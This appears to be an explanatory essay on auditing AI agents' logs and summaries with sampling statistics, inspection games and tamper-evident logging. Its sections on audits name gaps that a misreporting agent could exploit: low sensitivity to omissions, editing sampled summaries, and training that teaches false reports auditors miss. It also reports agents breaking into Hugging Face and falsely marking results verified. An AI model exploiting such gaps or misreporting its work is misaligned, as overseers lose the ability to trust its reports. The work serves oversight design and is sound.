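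Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of records the reviewer reads under each summary and ρ is the correlation between errors on two records under the same summary. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of an average of *m* results. When ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and nothing is lost, but when ρ is 1, the records under a summary are either all right or all wrong, so together they count as one. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the reviewer needs about 1,106 records instead of 299, or all ten records under each of 111 summaries.

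For an audit that finds no errors, 1,106 is close to the worst case. A standard model in which each summary has its own error rate gives about 700. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and a company would have to estimate the real value from its own audits.

The easiest remedy is to spread the reading out, taking one record from each of 299 summaries. Election audits show how much reading this can avoid. Lindeman and Stark note that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts. A method called ONEAudit lets auditors check individual ballots even where only precinct totals exist. For a California presidential contest with accurate results and a 5% risk limit, Stark (2023) calculates that auditors would need to check about 70 ballots with ONEAudit, compared with about 26,700 if they checked whole batches.

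Reading every record under a summary still makes sense when the goal is to estimate what share of summaries are faulty, because each summary is then one draw. It also makes sense after a reviewer finds a lost record, since the other nine under that summary are then more suspect than most. The reviewer should leave those nine out of the estimated error rate, though, because they were not selected at random.

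Spreading the sample doesn't help with predictions about next month if the summarizing model has changed, because the new version may have a new blind spot that affects every summary.

### Sampling what the filter let through

Many companies will let an AI filter decide which records deserve attention. As with Anthropic's usage summaries, auditors who read only the flagged records can't learn what the filter missed, so they also need to check a random sample of the unflagged ones.

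OpenAI includes such a sample in the system it described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026). The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI set them to flag generously. According to NDTV Profit, a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag still goes to the next layer, where an AI reviewer examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. The news site Diario TI reports that OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes catch unknown kinds of misalignment.

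If the probes never flag a certain behavior, it has to occur about 59 times before the sample has a 95% chance of including it, as with the Anthropic traffic sampled at the same rate. The AI reviewer must then recognize it. If the reviewer finds nothing in the sample, OpenAI can be 95% confident that the probes missed fewer than 59 cases, however much traffic there was. Each case the reviewer finds represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic, so even two or three would mean that the probes have a serious gap.

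OpenAI sends some of its most sensitive work straight to the AI reviewer, without using the probes or relying on the 5%. This applies to frontier reinforcement-learning runs (training in which its most advanced models learn from rewards) and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. The approach resembles the plan to read all 100 severe records, although here an AI system does the reading. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did not publish detection rates.

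Coverage also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behavior were not active in that evaluation. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now monitors frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

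Tests designed to provoke bad behavior can't replace the random sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests in which AI agents try to make a model misbehave, alongside fixed evaluations and observation of real use. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a news article on that post, notes that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often the problems arise in real work. Reviewers can use provoked failures to decide what to look for, but they need random records to learn how common those failures are.

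### AI labels on everything, human labels on a few

An AI judge, meaning a model that grades other models' work, can check every record, though with errors that may lean in one direction. People can check only a few, but more reliably. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, combines the two. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply it to AI judges. The estimate is

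corrected rate = AI's rate on the large set − average of (AI label − human label) on the small set

where a label is 1 for a faulty record and 0 for a sound one. Suppose the judge marks 3% of 10,000 records as faulty. People and the judge then both label a further 500 random records from the same traffic, and the judge marks 15 while people find 10 faults. The judge's rate is one percentage point too high, so the corrected estimate is 2%. Chen and colleagues show that the correction removes the bias on average for samples of any size, without separate estimates of how often the judge misses faults or raises false alarms. It does require the human labels to be correct, and the small set to be a random sample that includes records the judge passed.

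How much reading this saves depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they disagree on 7 of the 500 records in this example, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 640 human labels alone, a modest gain. The gain is larger when faults are common. If 20% of records were faulty and the judge disagreed with people on 5% of records, with its errors split evenly between missed faults and false alarms, the corrected estimate from 500 human labels would be about as precise as one from 1,400 human labels alone.

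For rare events, the basic method can be worse than ignoring the AI. If one record in 1,000 is serious and the judge is wrong about one in 100, the judge's errors outnumber the serious records. The company would then need about ten times as many human labels as it would without the judge. A later version, PPI++, by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, avoids most of this problem by giving the AI labels less weight when they don't help.

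Other 2026 papers on the statistics of AI judges include *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, *Noisy but Valid* and, on small samples, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. But better estimates of an average won't locate the one record in 10,000 that matters. To find such records, a company will usually get more from an AI judge by having it choose records for people to read, along with a random sample of those it passed.

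## When the auditor misses errors

The sample sizes so far assume that a reviewer recognizes every error they read, and no reviewer does. Sensitivity, written *s*, is the probability that a reviewer recognizes an error that is in front of them. If a share *p* of the summaries is faulty, a random draw turns up a fault that the reviewer notices with probability *p* × *s*, so the sample-size formula becomes

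*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ps*)

A reviewer that catches 60% of faults needs 498 clean readings, instead of 299, to show that the fault rate is below 1%. If the reviewer stops at 299, the audit shows only that the rate is below about 1.7%.

| Sensitivity | Clean readings for a 1% limit | Complete readings of all records for a 95% chance of catching one particular error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 1 |
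| 80% | 373 | 2 |
| 60% | 498 | 4 |
| 40% | 748 | 6 |
| 20% | 1,497 | 14 |

An auditor estimating an error rate can make up for low sensitivity by reading more records, but that may not be enough to find a single catastrophe. An auditor with 60% sensitivity who reads all 10,000 records still has a 40% chance of missing the one session in which an agent copied out customers' passwords. Getting that chance below 5% would take four such auditors who each read everything, and their misses would have to be independent, which is unlikely if the session is hard to recognize.

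The formula requires the reviewer's average sensitivity to the errors that actually occur. If reviewers never recognize some kind of error, no number of clean readings can put an upper limit on how common it is. This matters most for tracing, because the reviewer has to recognize a raw record as serious before checking whether it reached the top. At 60% sensitivity, finding 59 serious records takes about 98,000 readings instead of 59,000, and those 59 will tend to be the obvious ones. If they are also obvious to the summarizers, the audit will overestimate how reliably the tree passes serious records to the top.

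### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Suppose a colleague alters 20 sound summaries, for instance by deleting the sentence about a disabled test, and mixes them into the sample. If the reviewer finds 12, the estimate is 60%. But 20 is a small number, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 81%. A cautious company would plan for the bottom of that range, which raises the sample for a 1% limit to about 830. (Its overall confidence is then at least 92.5%, because the true sensitivity could be lower still.)

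Planting more errors narrows the range. If the reviewer found 60 out of 100, the cautious sample would fall to about 600. Even a perfect score on 20 planted errors supports a sensitivity of only 83%, which requires a sample of 359. The result also helps estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. A reviewer who found 60% of the planted errors and nine real ones probably missed about six more real ones.

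Planted items can test the summary tree too. A company writes a raw record in which an agent does something serious, puts it among the real records, and checks whether it reaches the top report. If the company plants 59 of these and all of them reach the top, it can be 95% confident that the tree loses fewer than 5% of items like them. Nobody has to read 59,000 records to find 59 serious ones. When a planted item disappears, staff can check each summary above it to find the step that dropped it.

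Planting all 59 records in one batch would distort the test, since the example has only ten real serious records and the upper summaries have limited space. The company could instead plant about five in each of a dozen reports. Somebody outside the reporting chain also has to keep a list of the planted records, so that nobody suspends an agent over something that never happened.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. People can only plant errors that somebody has thought of, and reviewers are most likely to look for those. An inserted event may also contradict the rest of the log. If an agent deletes a database and then keeps querying it, a reader may notice the inconsistency without recognizing that the deletion was harmful.

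Software engineers have planted faults in programs since the 1970s to see whether their tests catch them. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Just and colleagues, which found that detection of planted faults correlated with detection of real ones in the programs they studied. This supports using planted errors to compare two reviewers. It gives less support to the 60% figure itself, because a reviewer could be ranked correctly against others and still catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones.

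Xue's own experiments show how planting errors can give misleading results. Xue planted rule violations in the logs of AI trading and tool-using agents, then had two AI models look for them. In the first version, an edit to one number broke a second rule that the answer key didn't list, so the scoring penalized a model for correctly reporting it. In a corrected version, for five of six combinations of model and log type, the model found a given violation less often when the same log contained another. The median change across all six was a drop of 27 percentage points. Testing with one planted error per record may therefore overestimate an auditor's sensitivity on records with several errors.

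### Comparing two reviewers' findings

Capture–recapture needs no planted errors. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. In an audit, two reviewers, A and B, read the same summaries separately. Suppose A finds 30 errors, B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the errors, there must be 40. In general,

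estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found

A and B found 36 different errors between them, so an estimated 4 remain. The estimate is rough because the counts are small, and a common 95% interval runs from 1 to 14 remaining errors.

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find an error that A found than one that A missed. Shared blind spots break that assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 60 errors, 20 of which neither reviewer can recognize. A and B could still list 30 and 24 errors with 18 in common, and the estimate would still be 40, but 24 errors would remain unfound instead of 4. Errors that are hard but not impossible for both reviewers to find also lower the estimate, but by less. Using two AI models as the reviewers doesn't avoid this problem if they tend to miss the same errors.

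False alarms usually push the estimate the other way, because two reviewers rarely invent the same error. If six of A's 30 findings were false and B shared none of them, the correct estimate would be 32. Somebody therefore has to confirm the findings before calculating the estimate, especially when the reviewers are AI models. In Xue's corrected experiment, one of the two models reported violations in 98 of 100 violation-free logs.

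In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made half of this comparison. They had AI models audit tests of other AI systems by checking each task's instructions, reference solution and scoring code against each other. Experts had separately found 24 problems in 50 bioinformatics tasks, and five models together matched 20 of them exactly, which suggests a sensitivity of 83% to problems that experts can spot. A capture–recapture estimate would also require knowing how many of the models' other findings were real.

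The creators of another set of tests confirmed 12 problems in it that the AI audit had found and several rounds of human review had missed. Tu and colleagues do not treat those 12 as a measure of sensitivity, because the list came from the audit and so leaves out whatever the audit missed.

### How well people check agents' work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents. The agent operated a web browser, and its interface, Magentic-UI, showed its steps, screenshots and summaries.

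In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the agent had added only two.

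In the second study, people judged an agent's finished work with the help of one of three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, they recognized the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain part of the gap. But several people who accepted a wrong answer said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, so an orderly account of an agent's work can evidently reassure a reader who should be looking for mistakes.

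For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and linked each requirement to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants used both the new interface and the original. Their accuracy was 77% with the new one and 73% with the original, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. At that sensitivity of 54%, a 1% limit takes about 550 clean readings.

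Participants who caught an error took about 230 seconds on the new interface, compared with 271 on the old one, although with so few people the interval includes no change. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 on the new interface and 3.6 on the old one. The requirement list may explain the higher confidence. The researchers had filled it in from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still received a green check mark.

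A larger experiment found similar overconfidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 usable cases and recognized it without fixing it in 4 more, so they noticed it in about 45% of cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

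In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required test, but in 23 of these it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it immediately, but rerunning the example would not. In five cases, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect but did not recognize what it meant.

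The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If we treat these shares as sensitivities, a company would need 398 clean readings for errors like those in the easy task and about 3,740 for errors like those in the hard one. If it planted only easy errors, its audit would be far too small for the hard ones.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that alertness varies over time. The share of defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results from the first three tasks, though practice may account for some of the rise. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that came directly after a task in which the agent's code visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could easily be wrong.

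If the pattern is real, it is a serious problem for audits, where a reviewer may read hundreds of clean records between errors. A burst of planted errors would then test reviewers while they are temporarily more alert. Planting a few errors continually would give a more realistic estimate of their miss rate, and might also keep them somewhat more alert.

### AI models as auditors

AI auditors can read far more than people can, but they have trouble with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests eight designs for an AI judge of clinical notes, using altered and clean versions of the same notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or changed content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The best design reached only 0.68 when the missing fact was critical.

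The gap was wider in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), where models reviewed answer keys for questions about word meanings. They caught 71–86% of planted wrong entries but restored only 10–15% of planted omissions. Those figures come from the weakest arrangement, a single model with no extra information. Using a stronger reviewer with a full list of candidate answers changed the size of the gap, but omissions were still missed more often than wrong entries. One large model also narrowed the gap, but by proposing many additions that the evidence didn't support.

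More specific instructions can help. In an earlier set of Xue's tests, telling the models which rule to check raised the share of violations they found from 30% to 83% for one model and from 32% to 93% for the other. However, a company can only name rules it has already thought of. Xue also doesn't report false alarms for that test.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) takes another approach to omissions in hospital summaries. It uses a model trained on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widespread. The model predicts which sentences in a patient's notes belong in a summary, and the system lists the important ones that an AI-written summary left out, at a cost of $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. It predicted the clinicians' choices better than a prompted AI judge did, but this doesn't measure how many harmful omissions it catches. The method would be hard to copy for agent logs because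 few companies have an archive of good human-written summaries to train on.

AI models also struggle to find errors in long logs. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI auditors 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents, averaging 65,000 tokens each. The best system used GPT-5.5 to examine each run in three ways and then weigh the results. In 45% of runs it named the exact step where the failure began, and in 32% it got the approximate location, the cause and the repair all right. Stronger models have appeared since. But the auditors knew that every run had failed, an important advantage they wouldn't have in a real audit.

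Many failed runs have evidence of the error in their logs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failures by teams of AI agents for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 68 of them, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the places as verified. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent noticed the problem and recovered. Claude judged that an independent reviewer could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, but nobody has rerun them to check, and the researchers haven't measured how well Claude's annotations agree with human ones.

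A report that an agent checked its work also needs checking. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) compared automated labels on agent logs with human judgments. The labels for whether an agent had verified its result were the least reliable, with an agreement score of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

AI auditors are easier to test than people. A company can plant 1,000 errors of one kind to measure the share an auditor catches to within about three percentage points, then repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. It should score each kind of error separately. An auditor that catches 80% of false additions and 12% of omissions needs 373 clean readings to put a 1% upper bound on the rate of false additions, but about 2,500 to do the same for omissions.

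## When the reporting system adapts to being audited

An audit can measure how many reports are false, or it can discourage false reports. The sample sizes given so far are for measurement and suit honest errors. A reporter with something to gain may respond to the audit, either by reporting more truthfully or by changing where and how it reports falsely. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the inspector the jobs of deterring violations and detecting any that still happen as quickly and reliably as possible.

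### The inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party is supposed to follow rules and another checks compliance with limited resources. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field began with arms control in the 1960s and now covers auditing, accounting and environmental surveillance.

In a simple version, an honest report is worth 0 to the reporter. A false report gains *g* if nobody detects it and loses *L* if somebody does. The auditor checks a share *a* of the reports and recognizes a false one with probability *s*, the auditor's sensitivity. A false report is then worth, on average,

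(1 − *as*) × *g* − *as* × *L* = *g* − *as*(*g* + *L*)

Honesty pays at least as well when this is zero or less, which means

*a* ≥ *g* / (*s*(*g* + *L*))

If a false report gains 1 when it goes undetected and loses 19 when caught, a perfect auditor has to check 5% of reports, while one with 60% sensitivity has to check 8.3%.

| Loss if caught, for a gain of 1 | Audit rate needed, perfect auditor | Audit rate needed, 60% sensitivity |
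|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | No rate is enough |
| 1 | 50% | 83% |
| 4 | 20% | 33% |
| 19 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 99 | 1% | 1.7% |

In the running example, deterrence requires auditing 8.3% of the 1,000 first-level summaries, which means 83 audits, or reading about 830 raw records. Showing that under 1% of those summaries are faulty takes more reading, at 2,600 records. In a larger operation, deterrence takes more reading than measurement, because it requires checking a fixed share of reports while measurement requires a nearly fixed number. With a million raw records, deterrence would require reading about 83,000 of them and measurement only about 3,000.

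The reporter can also choose which kind of false report to file. An auditor who catches 80% of false additions but only 12% of omissions needs to check 6.3% of reports to make additions unprofitable and 42% to make omissions unprofitable. If the auditor checked 10%, a reporter could still profit from omissions.

The auditor also has to keep checking when there is nothing to find. Suppose an audit costs a company $100 and catching a false report is worth $5,000 to it. If the company audits only when it expects to at least break even, it will stop once fewer than 2% of reports are false, and the reporter will then benefit from filing false reports again. In the stable outcome, the company audits 5% of reports, and 2% of all reports are false. If the company instead announces that it will audit slightly more than 5%, and the reporter believes it, the reporter has no reason to file any false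 reports. Avenhaus and colleagues call this commitment "leadership".

### Choosing the sample after the report is final

The company can announce the audit rate but has to keep the selection secret. If a reporter knows which summaries a reviewer will check, audits no longer give it a reason to be honest in the others. A random draw is better than a rule such as auditing every tenth record, which a reporter could learn. The company can still audit dangerous work at a higher rate, as long as the draw within each risk group is unpredictable and every group's rate is high enough to deter false reports.

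The summarizer should submit its summary, and the company should lock it, before anyone draws the audit sample. Otherwise, someone who learns which summaries were selected could correct only those, and the audit would miss errors in the rest. One way to lock a summary is to store its hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a character. Before the audit, the reviewer recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the stored one.

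None of this helps if the reporter can edit the raw records, because an altered log could match a false summary. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks how well agents' logs are protected on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, each entry is also linked to the one before by a hash, so changing an entry breaks the links that follow. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. Someone who controlled the entire log could still rebuild a hash chain, so the chain needs an outside anchor, such as a copy of the latest hash on a separate system.

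Such protection is rare. Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. But the protection doesn't seem to add much delay. In their tests, a control layer that checked actions before they ran and wrote tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Because this layer writes the log, the agent also doesn't write the evidence about itself.

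A protected log can still be incomplete. Some work may never reach it, as happened with the Anthropic employee's unlogged agents, and the entries may lack a detail the auditor needs. Nian and colleagues point out that if a rule requires approval before an action and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether an agent broke the rule, however many events the log contains.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

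The inspection game predicts that a credible threat of an audit reduces cheating. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested this in 608 villages in East and Central Java. Each was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel under a national program financed by a World Bank loan. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. A village team bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the money.

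Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose subdistricts where every study village would learn, after receiving its funding but before construction, that it was certain to be audited. This gave 283 villages expecting an audit and 325 facing the usual odds. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. To show the threat was real, they audited one village in each chosen subdistrict during construction.

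Olken measured corruption separately. After construction, engineers dug ten core samples from each road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and asked villagers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost without theft. Nobody told the villages about the engineering survey until the surveyors arrived.

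Missing spending on the roads averaged 27.7 percentage points in the ordinary villages and 19.2 in villages expecting an audit, a reduction of about 30%. The exact size is uncertain. When Olken compared only villages within the same randomization group, the estimated reduction for roads fell to 4.8 points and was no longer statistically significant, partly because this removed 13 of the 50 groups. For roads together with related works such as culverts, the reduction was about nine points by every method.

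The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement. Villages that auditors had visited during construction did no better than those audited only after the engineers had finished measuring.

About a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. One explanation is that, as in the inspection game, a false report is penalized only if the auditor can prove it false and somebody imposes the penalty. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as improperly kept ledgers or missing receipts. Very few cases, if any, had enough evidence for a prosecution. Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending fell to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose.

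Some of the corruption may also have changed form. The auditors checked the accounts and the construction but not who got the jobs. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay; the average for all households was 30%. Olken considers favouritism the more likely explanation, though officials facing an audit might have hired people they trusted to do good work.

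An audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing perhaps 25% or 50% of villages might have achieved most of the benefit for less money, but the experiment tested only audit rates of 4% and 100%.

He also tested monitoring by villagers. Inviting hundreds more people to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on total losses. Anonymous comment forms reduced losses only when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads did, the comments were more favourable, which suggests that officials had steered the forms towards their supporters.

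### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied auditors rather than the people they audit in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit annual environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. At most plants, measuring the pollution properly would have cost more than the average audit fee of about 24,000 rupees.

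The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that 20% would be checked but not which plants the colleges would visit. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

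The researchers also had the colleges re-measure a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter in the air, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

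The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the program. But under the new rules, auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that range.

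Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's practice of mostly reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much the random re-measurement achieved alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Re-measurement would probably have been weak without the other changes, because a factory could still have hired the most lenient auditor.

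A company could use the same structure to reduce human reading. If an AI auditor checks 100 of the 1,000 first-level summaries and people recheck a random 20 of those, the people read about 200 raw records instead of 1,000. The AI auditor should not know which 20 summaries people will recheck. The team that built the agents should not choose the auditor, because the team has motives even if the auditor has none.

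### What a model can lose

A model doesn't pay fines, and it can't lose an election like a village head or a fee like an audit firm, so the loss *L* has to come from what the company does after catching a false report. The company can retrain the model, withdraw it or take away some of its permissions.

Retraining fits the inspection game best. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well on average. Suppose a false report of success scores 1 if the auditor misses it and −19 if the auditor catches it, while an honest report of failure scores 0. If a perfect auditor checks 3% of reports, false ones average 0.4 points and training will tend to encourage them. At 8%, they average −0.6 and training will tend to discourage them. The model doesn't need to know about the audits or calculate its chances of being caught.

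The developer can set the penalty as high as it likes, but a severe penalty also does more harm when an accusation is false. If an auditor with 60% sensitivity also wrongly accuses 10% of the honest reports it reads, the required audit rate rises from 8.3% to 9.9%. If the auditor wrongly accuses 98% of them, as one of Xue's AI auditors did with clean logs, the required rate exceeds 70% even if the auditor catches every false report.

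Penalizing honest bad news is a bigger problem because it increases the share of reports that must be audited. Suppose an agent loses 9 points for admitting a mistake. A perfect auditor would then have to check 50% of reports, instead of 5%, to make honesty the better choice. If the agent loses as many points for admitting the mistake as for hiding it and getting caught, the auditor would have to check every report. The penalty should therefore apply mainly to the false report, with a much smaller one, or none, for the underlying mistake.

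It is less clear whether the prospect of being withdrawn or losing permissions deters a model, which would have to anticipate the loss during its task and act to avoid it. These measures limit harm even if they don't deter the model, since an agent that can no longer delete data can't delete more of it. They may also influence people, since a vendor has a commercial reason to make its summarizer accurate if a customer might withdraw it.

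### When retraining is enough

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), describes conditions in which continued training could keep errors under control. In *Low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if we care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In such a situation, a small number of decisions can't do much damage, and AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

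His argument is that developers then don't need to predict every difficult case. They can train on the cases that arise. When the work changes, the system may perform badly for a while, but further training corrects it, and the errors in the meantime cost little. If ρ is the most that one decision can matter, *k* is the delay in decisions before new training takes effect, and *T* is the total number of decisions, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, within a constant multiple of

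ρ × *k* × √*T*

Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles this limit, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simpler learning problems, but not for neural networks, where Christiano relies on informal reasoning. The argument also assumes that training rewards the right thing, but auditors can't supply training data to correct errors they can't recognize. Christiano warns that even in a low-stakes world, conditions could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

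Sampling lengthens the delay before retraining. Suppose a summarizer writes 1,000 summaries a day, of which 1% are faulty, and an auditor with 60% sensitivity checks 8.3% of them. The auditor will find about one fault every two days. If retraining requires 50 examples, the company will wait about 100 days, during which the summarizer will produce about 1,000 faulty summaries. At an average of $10 each, these would cost $10,000, which many companies could accept, but that average is irrelevant if just one of them hides a $10 million loss.

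This is the main objection to relying on sampled audits and retraining, and Christiano does not claim to answer it. He divides alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes, and addresses only the first. An auditor who checks 8.3% of reports with 60% sensitivity has about a 5% chance of catching any particular false report. That may be enough to remove the reporter's incentive to file false reports, but any it files anyway still has a 95% chance of getting through. On average, 19 would get through before the auditor caught one. The reporter's gain may also be larger when it has something serious to hide. If the gain rises from 1 to 19 and the penalty stays at 19, even a perfect auditor has to check half the reports to remove the incentive.

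### Keeping some checks out of training

Training on audit findings may also teach a model to file false reports that the auditor doesn't recognize, since these avoid the penalty just as truthful reports do. A falling rate of detected faults could therefore mean that the summaries have improved or that the audit now misses a larger share of the remaining faults. The extra jobs for relatives in Indonesia may be a human example of the same problem, because the officials changed something that the auditors did not examine.

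The usual response is to keep some checks out of training, and both field experiments did something similar. The government auditors in Indonesia never saw the engineers' measurements. In Gujarat, the re-measurements at plants under the old rules did not affect anyone's pay, and the researchers did not send them to the regulator. The auditors therefore had no reason to tailor their reports to those checks.

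For a summarizer, the held-out check should use a different method as well as different records. If the same AI auditor reads a fresh random sample, it will miss the same faults as before. People could instead compare the summaries with the full raw records, or a different model could look for omissions. Suppose the regular audits show that faults have fallen from 5% to 1%. A held-out sample of 300 summaries should contain about three faults if the improvement is real and about 15 if the rate is still 5%, a difference too large to be chance.

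The drawback of holding checks out of training is that the company can't train on the faults they reveal. It can still correct the report, restore deleted data or suspend an agent. But if it keeps changing the training until the held-out results look good, it is in effect training on those results and will need a new check.

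## Two or more independent summary trees

A company can have two separate systems summarize the same raw records and compare the two top reports. Where the reports differ, at least one is probably wrong, and a reviewer opens the records to find out which. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe a similar check on a Swedish railway, which ran two separately written programs to control its signals and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed.

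Writing every program several times was expensive, so the method stayed mostly in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models have made code cheap. A second summary tree also adds fairly little human work, because it roughly doubles the AI reading while people read only the disagreements.

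Running one summarizer twice would gain little. The trees should differ in three ways:

- They should use different models, because a model that doesn't recognize a certain harm will miss it in both trees.
- They should have separately written instructions, because two good models can both leave out deleted data if nobody told them it mattered.
- They should group the records differently. A serious record may lose its place in a summary to nine dramatic neighbours in one tree but stand out among nine dull ones in the other.

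The two systems should not see each other's summaries, but both have to read the same raw records. Work that nobody logged will therefore be missing from both reports, and text that an outsider plants in a record will reach both systems.

### Common fields for comparing reports

If one report includes "an agent disabled a failing test" and the other includes "test configuration adjusted", simple software can't tell whether they describe the same event. Another AI model could probably match them, but it might also overlook the difference in meaning that the comparison is meant to find.

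Knight and Leveson faced a simpler version of this problem in their experiment. An earlier study had found that correct programs could appear to disagree because they did the same arithmetic in a different order. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers and required every program to produce the same 241 results for each test.

For agent logs, each summary could include a table alongside its prose, with one row for each serious event. Each row would list the raw record's ID number, the agent, the type of action, what it affected and whether anyone had authorized it. Software could then match rows by record number and type of action, and list those that appear in only one report.

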